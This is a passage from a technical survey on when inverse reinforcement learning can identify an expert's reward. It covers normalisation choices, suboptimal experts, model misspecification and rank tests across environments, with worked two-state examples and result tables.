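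Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalisation that places no restriction on preferences, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both have a point. Every softmax policy fits some reward with the required zeros, so behaviour in a single environment can never contradict the assumption, but the assumption can still be false. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no choices, so setting the anchor's reward to zero in one state loses no generality. Setting it to zero in all the other states as well assumes that the action is equally rewarding everywhere.

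### What a false anchor does to predictions

In the example, suppose the observer assumes that staying earns zero in both states, although staying in s1 earns 1. The first step gives values of 12.41 for s0 and 3.41 for s1. The second gives a reward of 9 for moving in s0 and −9 for moving in s1, which is the "payment for arriving" from the first section. Assuming that moving earns zero gives a third reward, which also differs from the true one.

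All of these rewards fit the expert's behaviour at γ = 0.9. The last column of the table shows what each one predicts if the expert becomes less patient and γ falls to 0.5.

| Assumption | Stay in s0 | Move in s0 | Stay in s1 | Move in s1 | Values at γ = 0.9 | Heads for s1 at γ = 0.9 | Heads for s1 at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (true reward) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12.41 and 13.41 | 71% | 62% |
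| v is zero | −1.241 | −0.341 | −0.341 | −1.241 | 0 and 0 | 71% | 71% |
| Staying earns zero | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 | 12.41 and 3.41 | 71% | 99% |
| Moving earns zero | −0.474 | 0 | 0.474 | 0 | 7.67 and 8.15 | 71% | 67% |

A less patient expert cares less about the next step's reward, so it moves to s1 less often. The observer who assumed that staying has zero reward predicts that it will move there more often. Under that observer's reward, moving to s1 gives an immediate reward of 9 but leads to a state whose value is 9 lower. At γ = 0.9, discounting reduces that later loss to 8.1, which leaves the correct advantage of 0.9. At γ = 0.5, the loss shrinks to 4.5 and the advantage of moving rises to 4.5.

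The same problem affects applied work. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that Aguirregabiria and Suzuki found in 2014 that these normalisations seriously bias predictions about changes in the transition law or the discount factor. Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulate firms that enter and leave a market. To estimate such a model, a researcher typically sets to zero the cost of entry, the fixed cost of operating or the scrap value, which is what a firm receives when it leaves. If the scrap value is set to zero but is actually positive, entry looks less attractive than it is. The estimated entry cost must then be too low, perhaps negative, to explain why firms enter. If the estimate is negative, a subsidy that cuts entry costs by some percentage takes money from entrants in the model, so the predicted effect can go in the wrong direction.

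Some predictions do not depend on the anchor. If an intervention adds a known amount to certain rewards, all the rewards that fitted before still differ only by shaping, so they predict the same new behaviour. The same is true if the intervention removes an action and leaves the rest of the environment unchanged. Predictions for a percentage change can depend on the anchor, because the change also rescales part of the shaping term. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) gives the general condition that data can determine a prediction only if every model that fits them makes the same one. It recommends that researchers state which normalisation they chose and which of their results depend on it.

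Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tested a normalisation with real data. In an earlier model of how American farmers use their land, Scott had set some of the costs of switching between crops and other uses to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added the resale prices of farmland, which they treated as a measure of the value function, since choices alone do not determine it. Using these prices, they rejected Scott's zeros. The model gave the same long-run response of land use to crop returns with and without the zeros, but the two versions predicted changes in opposite directions for a rise in the cost of replanting crops, similar to a fertiliser tax.

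## Imperfect experts and wrong assumptions about them

The formulas for the two main kinds of expert assume that the observer has the right model. But real experts make mistakes, and an observer can misjudge how they choose or how heavily they discount the future. If the observer knows roughly how much reward an expert loses through mistakes, those mistakes are extra evidence about the reward. An observer with the wrong model can recover a reward that fits the data perfectly but is maximised by doing the opposite of what the expert wants.

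### Adding imperfect experts to an optimal one

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) consider an observer who watches one optimal expert and several weaker ones in the same environment. A racing team, for example, can record test drivers and trainees as well as professionals. For each weaker expert i, the observer knows a bound ξ_i such that, from every starting state, the value of that expert's policy π_i is at most ξ_i below the optimal expert's.

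Since a policy's value under a feasible reward is V(s) minus its discounted penalties ζ, those penalties are exactly what a weaker expert loses, and the bound becomes

E_π_i[ Σ_t γ^t ζ(S_t, A_t) | S_0 = s ] ≤ ξ_i for every state s.

The new feasible set consists of all rewards that satisfy both this condition and the earlier formula. Each weaker expert adds one linear inequality in ζ per state. V does not appear in these inequalities, so weaker experts do not reduce the ambiguity from potential shaping.

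A weaker expert shrinks the feasible reward set only if it sometimes plays an action that the optimal expert never plays. The bound on how much value it loses relative to the optimal expert must also be small enough. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), so a bound at or above that level rules out no rewards.

Suppose the second expert in the two-state example always stays where it is. Starting in s0, it incurs the penalty ζ(s0, stay) at every step, for a total of 10 ζ(s0, stay). Under the true reward it loses 9. If the observer knows this and sets ξ = 9, then ζ(s0, stay) can be at most 0.9, which is its true value. Doubling the true reward would raise the penalty to 1.8, so this bound rules out the doubled reward, which the optimal expert's behaviour alone could not do.

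But the inequalities only set upper limits. Setting every ζ to zero satisfies all of them, so constant rewards remain feasible no matter how many weaker experts the observer adds.

### What the weaker experts cost in samples

To study how many queries a learner needs to estimate the feasible set, Poiani and colleagues assume access to a simulator. Each time the learner queries a state and action, the simulator returns a next state and one action from every expert. The estimate must be within ε of the true set with probability at least 1 − δ. The error is the Hausdorff distance between the two sets, which is the largest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other.

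The problem is at least as hard as with a single optimal expert. Let π_min be the smallest probability with which the weaker experts play the actions they use, and let q be the largest ξ_i divided by π_min. If q is below 1, some problems also require a number of queries on the order of

q² S log(1/δ) / (ε² π_min).

Rare actions require more samples because the upper limit on ζ(s, a) is inversely proportional to the probability of the action, so a small error in a small probability can change the limit greatly. Comparing this requirement with the one for a single expert suggests that it matters only when actions are very rare. Ignoring constant factors, it is the larger of the two only if π_min is below (1 − γ)²/A, which is 0.005 with two actions and γ = 0.9.

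Sampling every state and action equally often is enough to match these lower bounds, up to logarithmic factors, when no ξ_i exceeds π_min. If any ξ_i is larger, the guarantee requires more samples. In the example, ξ is 9 and π_min is 1, so it requires about 81 times as many. Poiani and colleagues do not know whether a better analysis of the algorithm would remove this factor or whether the problem is that much harder.

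### Learning from imperfect experts alone

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* drops the assumption that experts are optimal. The observer declares a bound ξ_k for each expert k, finds all the rewards under which that expert loses at most ξ_k, and keeps only the rewards that meet this condition for every expert. The loss is averaged over a random starting state and multiplied by 1 − γ, and rewards are non-negative and add up to 1. The main assumption is that no declared bound excludes a reward the observer is trying to recover.

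Adding an expert never enlarges the feasible reward set. It strictly shrinks the set if the new expert's bound is below α/z, where z is the number of state-action pairs that earlier experts visited and α is the share of discounted time that the new expert spends on other pairs. The reward that assigns 1/z to each pair the earlier experts visited and zero to all others was feasible before, because those experts all earn the maximum under it. The new expert falls short of the maximum by α/z, which exceeds its bound, so this reward is no longer feasible.

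The paper measures success by a "gap": the most that the truly optimal policy could lose under any reward still in the set. It proves two upper limits on the gap:

- The gap is at most the distance from the optimal occupancy measure to that of some expert, plus that expert's bound. Weighted averages of experts also count. This result is useful when the experts are close to optimal, singly or on average.
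- The gap is at most δ if the experts can expose every reward under which the optimal policy loses more than δ. For each such reward r̃, there must be an expert k and a reward r′ that makes the optimal policy optimal. Expert k's loss under r′ must be within δ of its bound without exceeding it, and the optimal policy's lead over expert k must be larger under r̃ than under r′.

The second result follows from adding two losses. Under r̃, the optimal policy loses more than δ, and expert k does worse than the optimal policy by more than ξ_k − δ. Expert k's total loss therefore exceeds ξ_k, so the observer discards r̃. The result requires the declared bounds to be tight, but no expert has to be near-optimal.

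### How much an imperfect expert can reveal

The second result requires more than experts who together take every action in every state. Suppose the agent in the two-state example starts in either state with equal probability, and the true reward is scaled to 0.5 in s1 and 0 in s0. One expert always stays and another always moves, so together they meet that condition. Each loses 0.225 under the true reward, and also under the mirror-image reward of 0.5 in s0 and 0 in s1. The observer therefore cannot tell which state is better, even with perfectly accurate bounds.

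An expert who heads for s1 90% of the time is more useful. This expert loses 0.045 under the true reward and 0.405 under the mirror image, so an accurate bound on the expert's loss excludes the mirror image. But some mixtures of the mirror image and the constant reward stay in the set, because mixing a reward with the constant reward reduces every loss in proportion and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. With one part mirror image to eight parts constant reward, the expert loses exactly 0.045. The policy that is optimal under the true reward loses 0.05 under this mixture, so the gap is at least 0.05.

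The same argument applies whenever all the declared bounds are positive. Every ranking of policies then remains feasible in some diluted form, so the gap cannot reach zero unless the optimal policy is optimal under every reward. Imperfect experts can bring the observer close to the right set, but exact recovery requires an optimal expert, whose bound is zero. In practice, the paper avoids diluted rewards by choosing the feasible reward under which the experts outperform a poor baseline policy by the largest average margin.

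### The experiments

The paper tests its method on a 20 × 20 grid where the agent has to reach one corner and can use 20 portals that move it to other squares. In the first test, expert k knows how to use k of the portals, so experts with a higher k are better and the twentieth is optimal. In the second, each expert knows only one portal, and each knows a different one. The paper compares its method with a maximum-entropy method, which fits one reward to all the recordings by assuming that experts choose better actions more often. The table gives the truly optimal policy's loss under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

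| Test | Method | 1 expert | 20 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled experts | Intersecting sets | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled experts | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Specialists in one portal each | Intersecting sets | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Specialists in one portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The test with specialists is the better test of learning without an optimal expert, because the first test eventually includes one. Maximum entropy barely improves as specialists are added, because most of them ignore any given portal and the pooled data make ignoring it look right. Every expert had the same declared bound of 0.1 regardless of how many portals it knew, so the method did not need accurate individual bounds here.

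A second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to calculator tools. Each of five simulated experts could use one tool and made dummy calls for the others. The researchers measured how often the trained model scored the correct answer above an answer with at most one faulty call. It did so 63.7% of the time with one expert and 75.2% with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%, worse than the 50% that a constant reward would achieve. Simulated experts with such clear-cut gaps in their knowledge are easier to combine than people whose mistakes overlap.

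### If a declared bound is wrong

If the bound is too loose, too many rewards stay in the set. For example, if the observer sets it at 0.2 for the expert who heads for s1 90% of the time, a mixture of the true reward and its mirror image, with almost half the weight on the mirror image, becomes feasible and the gap rises to at least 0.22. A bound that is too strict violates the paper's main assumption. With a bound of 0.01, the true reward is no longer feasible at its original scale, but the same reward scaled down to 22% is feasible and still ranks policies correctly.

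Mistaking a bad expert for a good one is worse. Suppose an expert heads for s0 90% of the time, and the observer assumes it loses at most 0.045 when it actually loses 0.405. The mirror-image reward, which favours s0, is then feasible at full scale, while the true reward is feasible only when scaled down to a ninth, so the expert's behaviour appears to support the wrong reward.

The feasible reward set is never empty, because every expert is optimal under a constant reward. The observer therefore can't rely on an empty set to reveal a wrong assumption about the expert. When the bounds are unknown, the paper suggests starting with loose values and tightening them while monitoring the reward's performance on validation data and how badly it violates the constraints.

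### Which changes of reward leave behaviour unchanged

An observer who assumes the wrong bound misjudges how good the expert is, but the observer can also be wrong about how the expert chooses. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares optimal, entropy-regularised and Boltzmann-rational models of the expert.

The Boltzmann-rational expert plays each action with probability proportional to exp(β Q⋆(s, a)), where Q⋆ is the ordinary optimal Q-value and β > 0 sets how strongly the expert favours better actions. It chooses as though it will behave optimally from the next step on, whereas the entropy-regularised expert counts its own future randomness as a benefit. The two models generally give different policies, but in the two-state example both give 71% when β and λ are 1, because both states offer the same choices.

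Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next state as well. This allows another change to the reward that no behaviour can reveal, which they call redistribution. It raises the reward for one outcome of an action and lowers it for another so that the average stays the same. They assume that an optimal expert plays every optimal action, so the penalty ζ is strictly positive for each action it does not play.

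| Model of the expert | Changes that leave its behaviour the same | What its behaviour identifies in the source environment |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Shaping, redistribution, and any change to the penalties ζ that keeps them positive | Which policies are optimal |
| Boltzmann-rational | Shaping and redistribution | How all policies rank |
| Entropy-regularised | Shaping and redistribution | How all policies rank |

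The Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised models leave the same ambiguity about the reward, but an observer who applies each to the same recorded behaviour can infer rewards with different optimal policies.

### When a wrong model does no harm

Suppose the observer uses a model f but a different process g generates the data. Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

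1. Any reward that fits the data under f is equivalent to the reward that produced the data under g.
2. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can explain.
3. When f is the right model, it identifies the reward up to equivalence.
4. f and g are different.

Two rewards can be called equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies the same way.

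The Boltzmann-rational model gives the right optimal policies as long as the expert takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often. It meets the stricter standard of ranking policies correctly only if nothing except β is wrong. Likewise, the entropy-regularised model ranks policies correctly only if nothing except λ is wrong.

The optimality model does not allow for errors. If mistakes lead an expert to take every action occasionally, an observer who assumes the expert is optimal must conclude that all actions are equally good.

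An example shows how much the choice of model matters. Suppose an expert with the original true reward, 0 in s0 and 1 in s1, leaves s0 95% of the time but stays in s1 only 55% of the time, perhaps through carelessness. The best action is still the most common one in both states.

An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 calculates that staying in s0 loses 2.94, the logarithm of 95/5, and moving in s1 loses 0.20. The true loss is 0.9 in both cases. The observer identifies the optimal policy but misranks other policies. With a random start, always staying and always moving are equally good under the true reward, but the observer thinks always moving is much better.

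An observer who assumes an entropy-regularised expert with λ = 1 gets even the optimal policy wrong. One reward that fits is log π, which gives −0.05 for moving and −3.00 for staying in s0, and −0.80 for moving and −0.60 for staying in s1. Starting from s1, always moving is worth −4.45 and staying for ever is worth −5.98, so the optimal policy under this reward leaves s1. Every other reward that fits differs only by shaping and has the same optimal policy. The observer believes that the expert values the near-random choice in s1, which has an entropy of 0.69 compared with 0.20 in s0, and so infers that s1 itself has a lower reward.

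### A wrong discount factor or transition law

The observer can also have the right model of choice but the wrong environment. Suppose the expert is optimal for the true reward, and the observer assumes that γ = 0.9 and that moving always works. The observer considers a reward that differs from the true one only in that staying in s0 earns 0.89. Under these assumptions, the reward fits the behaviour because moving is worth 9 and staying in s0 for ever is worth only 8.9. The table shows what happens if the expert's actual environment was slightly different.

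| Environment | Staying in s0 for ever | Moving to s1 and staying there | Best under the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 8.9 | 9 | Move |
| γ is really 0.85 | 5.93 | 5.67 | Stay |
| One attempt in five to leave s0 fails | 8.9 | 8.78 | Stay |

The expert moves in all three environments. In the last two, an agent that follows the candidate stays in s0 and earns nothing under the true reward.

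An entropy-regularised expert leaves no freedom in ζ, but a wrong environment can still do harm through potential shaping. Suppose the observer assumes P̂ and γ̂ when the true values are P and γ. Shaping with a function φ cancels in the assumed environment, but in the true one it leaves an extra reward of

Σ_s′ [ γ P(s′ | s, a) − γ̂ P̂(s′ | s, a) ] φ(s′).

Because φ can be arbitrarily large, a tiny error in γ or P can leave a large extra reward. For example, with λ = 1, shaping the true reward with φ = 40 in s1 and 0 in s0 is still consistent with an expert who goes to s1 71% of the time if the observer assumes γ̂ = 0.9. If γ is actually 0.85, the shaped reward includes a penalty of 2 for going to s1 and predicts that the expert will go there only 24% of the time.

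Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. No model that is unaffected by shaping is robust to a wrong discount factor, however small the error, unless actions have no influence on the next state. Models that are unaffected by redistribution are also not robust to a wrong transition law. Skalse and Abate measure the resulting error by a distance between rewards, which runs from 0 for the same ranking of policies to 1 for the opposite ranking, and show that no such model can guarantee an error below 0.5. Because of the same invariances, the learned reward is not guaranteed to transfer to a new environment.

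The proof for a wrong transition law relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If the observer believes that moves never fail, the reward for a failed move can be anything, say 100, without affecting the fit. If moves out of s0 do sometimes fail, an agent with this reward would leave s1 just for the chance to fail on the way back. Skalse and Abate note that this construction is impossible when rewards depend only on the state and action. But the candidate with the 0.89 reward depends only on the state and action, and its rewards all lie between 0 and 1, so neither restriction removes the danger.

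An observer who fits a reward using wrong values of γ and P can still recover the expert's policy by planning with the same wrong values, because the errors cancel. This is enough to imitate the expert in the source environment, but not to learn what the expert wants.

Small errors in the recorded policy can also be harmful. If λ is 1, the expert goes to s1 50.2% of the time when the reward for s1 is 0.01, and 49.8% of the time when it is −0.01. The policies are almost identical even though the preferences behind them are opposite. Skalse and Abate show that requiring rewards to have a minimum size does not solve this, because adding a large shaping term makes both rewards large without changing either policy.

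These theorems describe the worst reward that fits the behaviour, and an observer may well pick a better one. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

### How a harmful assumption shows

In a single environment, some reward that depends on the state and action always fits the expert's behaviour, even when the observer's assumption about the expert is wrong. If the observer assumes the expert is optimal, constant rewards fit any policy. Under the entropy-regularised model, every policy that plays all actions fits some reward. In the example with the careless expert, both observers fit the data perfectly.

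The feasible reward set can become empty if the observer restricts the reward further. In the two-state example, a reward that depends only on the state makes an entropy-regularised expert head for s1 equally often from both states, so no such reward can explain an expert that does so 95% of the time from one state and 55% from the other. The observer then knows that the restriction on the reward or the model of the expert is wrong, but not which. For a supposedly optimal expert, the warning sign is a set that contains only rewards under which all actions are equally good.

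Some errors show up directly in the recordings. For example, a single failed move refutes a transition law under which moves never fail. A wrong discount factor does not show up this way, so the observer may have to watch the expert in a second environment. If half of all attempts to leave s0 fail there, moving is worth only 8.18, and under the candidate reward that gives 0.89 for staying in s0, the expert should stay. The expert moves anyway, which rules out the candidate. But a failed prediction does not prove that the model of the expert was wrong, because the observer may have had the right model and chosen the wrong reward from a set that the first environment could not narrow down.

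## Testing whether the data identify the reward

For an entropy-regularised expert, the observer can test before recording any behaviour whether that behaviour will leave more than one candidate reward. The observer does this by calculating the rank of a matrix that depends only on the environments and on which rewards the observer is willing to consider.

In a single environment, the rewards that fit an entropy-regularised policy differ only by shaping terms,

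v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

with one term for each function v. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, present this as an extension of Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem. They allow the reward to depend on the next state, in which case the result holds only after averaging over next states, because redistribution also leaves the policy unchanged.

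The shaping terms form a space of S dimensions, one of which consists of the constant rewards. To identify the reward up to a constant, the observer must rule out all the non-constant shaping terms. A restriction on the reward might do this, or the expert's behaviour in a second environment might.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Suppose the observer knows that the reward depends only on the state. Two state-only rewards that fit the same policy differ by a shaping term, and that term must also depend only on the state. This happens when every action leads to next states with the same average v, or in matrix form

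(P_a1 − P_a) v = 0 for every action a,

where a1 is any fixed action. Constant functions always satisfy this, because each row of a transition matrix adds up to 1. Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour identifies a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when no other v satisfies it. An equivalent test is to stack the matrices P_a1 − P_a on top of one another and check that the result has rank S − 1.

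In the two-state example, staying in s0 leads to s0 and moving leads to s1, so the condition requires v(s0) = v(s1). Only constant functions satisfy this, so the expert's behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the expert goes to s1 71.1% of the time (log-odds of 0.9). Under a state-only reward, these log-odds must equal 0.9 (v(s1) − v(s0)), so v(s1) = v(s0) + 1. The formula of Theorem 1 then gives a reward of −1.241 + 0.1 v(s0) in s0 and −0.241 + 0.1 v(s0) in s1. These differ by 1, as they do under the true reward.

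The test can fail even when the expert's actions affect the next state. For example, suppose a counter on a ring of four squares, numbered 0 to 3, must move one square clockwise or anticlockwise at every step. It lands on an even square every second step whatever the expert does, so a bonus for even squares doesn't affect behaviour and the observer can't detect it. On a ring of five squares, a function v that assigns a value to each square can have the same value after a clockwise move as after an anticlockwise one, from every square, only if v is constant. The observer can therefore recover the reward up to a constant.

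Cao and colleagues turn this into a condition on which states can follow which. They call two states linked if both can follow the same state, under the same or different actions, or if a chain of such links connects them. If transitions are deterministic, the behaviour identifies a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. The same holds for random transitions if, in each state, the number of actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities equals the number of possible next states. On the ring of four, the even squares are linked to each other and so are the odd squares, but no even square is linked to an odd one.

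This condition clarifies an earlier result by Fu, Luo and Levine, who proposed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning in 2018. Their method trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from a learner's, and splits the classifier's score into a reward for the state and a shaping term. Kang shows that even with perfect training, the score equals only the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which the observer could have estimated directly. The reward can be separated from the shaping term only if it depends on the state alone, transitions are deterministic, the states are linked and fully covered, and training reaches its exact optimum.

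The restriction to state-only rewards may also be false. It imposes S(A − 1) equations on the S values of v, so with three or more actions most policies fit no state-only reward. When none fits, Cao and colleagues suggest that the observer could choose v by least squares, which in a sense makes the reward depend as little as possible on the action. A fit does not prove that the restriction is true. The "fine for deviating" in the example leads to the same 71.1% as the true reward, so if the expert's reward included this fine, the observer would find a state-only reward that fits perfectly but is wrong.

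### Rewards built from features

A less severe restriction is to write the reward as a weighted sum of d known features,

r(s, a) = w_1 f_1(s, a) + … + w_d f_d(s, a),

where no feature is a combination of the others. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a rank test for this case with two environments. The version for one environment works as follows.

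1. Build a matrix with one row for each state-action pair. Its first S columns give the shaping terms, so the rows for action a contain I − γP_a.
2. Add one column for each feature.
3. If the rank is S + d, no shaping term is a combination of features, and the behaviour identifies the weights exactly.
4. If some combination of features gives a constant reward, the highest possible rank is S + d − 1. Reaching it identifies the reward up to a constant.

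Suppose the example has one feature for being in s1 and another for moving. The matrix is 4 × 4 and has rank 4, so the behaviour identifies both weights exactly. No constant remains undetermined, because no combination of these features gives the same reward everywhere.

The extra feature lets the observer fit the careless expert from the previous section, whom no state-only reward could explain. With both features, exactly one reward fits, which gives 2.57 for being in s1 and 1.37 for moving. This reward is wrong, because the expert's true reward gives nothing for moving. The rank test assumes that the model of the expert and the list of features are right, and it cannot detect a mistake in either.

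### Adding a second environment

An observer who does not want to restrict the reward can watch the expert in two environments, or two experts with the same reward. Let the first environment have transition law P and discount factor γ, and the second P̃ and γ̃. Two rewards that fit both policies differ by a function that is a shaping term in both environments.

Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if constants are the only shaping terms they share. Formally, whenever two functions w and w̃ satisfy

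w(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ_s′ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

for every state and action, at least one of them must be constant. Rolland and colleagues point out that the other is then constant too.

Theorem 2 of Cao and colleagues applies to two entropy-regularised experts with the same reward in a value-distinguishing pair of environments. Either no reward fits both policies, or the policies identify the reward up to a constant. To prove this, write the reward once for each environment with the formula of Theorem 1, using value functions v and ṽ, and set the two expressions equal:

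λ log( π̃(a | s) / π(a | s) ) = [ v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ] − [ ṽ(s) − γ̃ Σ_s′ P̃(s′ | s, a) ṽ(s′) ].

The observer knows the left-hand side, so this is a system of SA linear equations in the 2S unknown values of v and ṽ. If it has two solutions, subtracting one from the other cancels the left-hand side, and the differences w and w̃ satisfy the equation in the definition, so they must be constant. The observer therefore knows v up to a constant, and Theorem 1 gives the reward up to a constant.

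The definition is hard to check directly because it concerns all possible functions. Rolland and colleagues replace it with an equivalent condition on the matrix of the linear system. For each action a, this matrix has a row of two blocks,

[ I − γP_a , −(I − γ̃P̃_a) ].

The policies identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2S − 1. It cannot have rank 2S, because adding a constant to the reward always gives another solution. Each drop in rank below 2S − 1 adds one dimension of ambiguity. With three environments, the corresponding matrix must have rank 3S − 1.

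Generic environments seem to satisfy the rank condition easily. Rolland and colleagues randomly generated transition laws for problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and all 100 trials gave the required rank of 35. They also tested a grid of 100 squares on which the agent sometimes takes a random step. Lowering the probability of a random step from 0.4 to 0.2 was enough to identify the reward, and so was changing only the discount factor.

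### Watching the same expert become less patient

If the two environments differ only in the discount factor, the condition becomes simpler. Any shared shaping term requires functions w and w̃ with

w − w̃ = P_a (γw − γ̃w̃) for every action a.

The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so (P_a1 − P_a)(γw − γ̃w̃) = 0. If the stacked matrix of differences has rank S − 1, then γw − γ̃w̃ is a constant c. By the equation above, w − w̃ also equals c, and since γ and γ̃ differ, w and w̃ are both constant. Rolland and colleagues show that this rank is also necessary. This is the same condition that identifies a state-only reward from one environment, so changing the discount factor will not reveal a bonus for even squares on the ring of four.

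The two-state example meets the condition. At γ = 0.9 the expert heads for s1 with probability 0.711, and at γ = 0.5 with probability 0.622, which gives log-odds of 0.9 and 0.5. Let d be the value of s1 minus the value of s0 in the first environment, and d̃ the same difference in the second. The formula of Theorem 1 expresses each difference between rewards in two ways:

| Difference in reward | From γ = 0.9 | From γ = 0.5 |
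|---|---|---|
| Moving in s0 minus staying in s0 | 0.9 − 0.9d | 0.5 − 0.5d̃ |
| Staying in s1 minus staying in s0 | 0.9 + 0.1d | 0.5 + 0.5d̃ |

The two expressions in each row must be equal. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives d = d̃, and the first equation then gives 0.4 = 0.4d, so d = 1. Moving and staying therefore earn the same reward in s0, while staying in s1 earns 1 more. The equation for moving in s1 gives the same reward as staying there. The observer has recovered the true reward up to a constant without assuming that it depends only on the state.

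The matrix has rank 3 and the system has four equations, so one equation is redundant and provides a check. The log-odds of heading for s1 can differ between the two states, but the difference must be the same at both discount factors. If it changes, no single reward fits both policies, and either the model of the expert is wrong or the reward changed between the two recordings.

### Environments that add no information

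If actions have no effect on the next state, the matrix P_a is the same for every action. All the rows of blocks are then identical and the rank is S, which is below 2S − 1 whenever there are at least two states. Suppose a coin toss decides the next state in the example, whatever the expert does. An expert who prefers s1 cannot act on this preference and chooses at random between staying and moving, at every discount factor. An expert's behaviour can still show that it prefers one action to another within a state, but not how rewards compare between states.

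A milder version of this problem is common in economics, where the state often includes an exogenous variable, such as the weather or the level of demand, whose next value depends only on its current value. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the variable is exogenous in every expert's environment, no number of experts can identify the reward, even up to a constant. The agent receives the same stream of weather-dependent bonuses whatever it does, so in each environment a bonus that depends only on the weather can be written as a shaping term using some function of the weather. In the ring of four, whether the counter is on an even or an odd square is such a variable.

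Additional experts may still reduce the ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues added a randomly changing wind to a grid, giving 400 states in total, and observed experts under different wind distributions. Each of the first four experts narrowed the set of rewards, but later ones did not narrow it further. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of useful experts depends on how many directions the wind can take.

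Another test used a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. With 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity, the matrix needed a rank of 799 but had a rank of only 552, which leaves 248 dimensions of ambiguity, including the constant. Rewards that depend on productivity alone account for only 20 of them. The two environments differed only in how strongly productivity fluctuated, so the second added little information about capital.

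In this model, profit is a weighted sum of sales, capital left after depreciation, and investment. Restricting the reward to weighted sums of these three features made it identifiable. The test for two environments then requires a rank of 2S + d, or 803, and the matrix had that rank, so the observer could recover the weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly. An economist who can list what enters a firm's profit may therefore learn more by restricting the reward to those features than by observing further changes in the environment.

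### Optimal experts and the missing scale

These rank conditions rely on action probabilities, which an optimal expert does not provide. Its choices give only inequalities on the reward. If these are strict, no finite number of observations can identify the reward exactly, but an observer who chooses the environments well can get as close as desired.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who can place an optimal expert in any environment with a given set of states, where the reward depends only on the state. They prove that two rewards lead to the same optimal policies in every such environment exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. No experiment can separate such rewards, so Amin and Singh set the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1 and try to recover the rest.

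The data cannot identify the reward's scale, because doubling every reward doubles the value of every option and leaves an optimal expert's choices unchanged. Constant rewards also fit the data after any number of experiments, so Amin and Singh guarantee recovery only for rewards that are not constant.

Their method has two stages and uses two actions:

1. Pair up the states, and let the expert either stay where it is for ever or switch to the other state of the pair. Its choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. One experiment can test all the pairs at once, so about log₂ d experiments find the best of d states, and a similar tournament finds the worst.
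2. In each remaining state, let the expert choose between staying there for ever and a gamble. The gamble leads to the best state with some probability and otherwise to the worst, and the agent then stays there for ever. If the expert gambles, the state's reward is no higher than the gamble's average. The observer changes the probability and repeats, halving the range of possible rewards each time.

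Suppose the worst state has reward 0, the best has reward 1, and a third has reward 0.4. The expert accepts a gamble with a 50% chance of the best state and rejects one with a 25% chance, so the third state's reward must lie between 0.25 and 0.5. After seven such choices, the observer knows this reward to within 0.008. All the remaining states can share the same experiments, and the number of experiments needed for an error of ε grows only as log(d/ε).

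Few observers can change the environment so freely. When the observer must choose from a limited list of environments, Amin and Singh propose picking the one guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of candidate rewards. Because later experiments tend to eliminate less, this greedy rule can nearly match the best possible strategy with only a logarithmic factor more experiments.

One test of the approach used a grid of 100 squares where the observer could build walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With only one maze, every combination of maze and selection rule tested left an average largest error of more than 5. Walls help because they change the distances to rewards, and an expert that gives up a distant large reward for a nearby smaller one reveals something about their relative size. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also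 uses several tasks to resolve the ambiguity, aiming to generalise to new tasks.

### Why a last step can identify the reward

With a finite horizon, a single environment may be enough to identify the reward, because each date acts like a separate environment. If the terminal reward is zero, an entropy-regularised expert makes its last decision as if its discount factor were 0, while its previous decision also depends on future rewards. If the reward is the same at every date, comparing the policies at these two dates helps to separate immediate reward from future value.

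Suppose the two-state example ends after a fixed number of decisions. At the last decision, the expert chooses between moving and staying with equal probability in both states, so the observer learns that the two actions earn the same reward in each state. At the decision before, the expert heads for s1 71.1% of the time. Because the immediate rewards are equal, the log-odds of 0.9 must come entirely from the discounted future. State s1 must therefore be worth 1 more than s0 at the last step, which means its reward is 1 higher. With an infinite horizon, the observer sees 71.1% at every date and never sees the final choice that separates immediate rewards from future value.

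Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that finite horizons can identify rewards in this way, for deterministic transitions and a terminal value of zero. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions and to any known terminal reward. Their finite-horizon theorem has two conditions:

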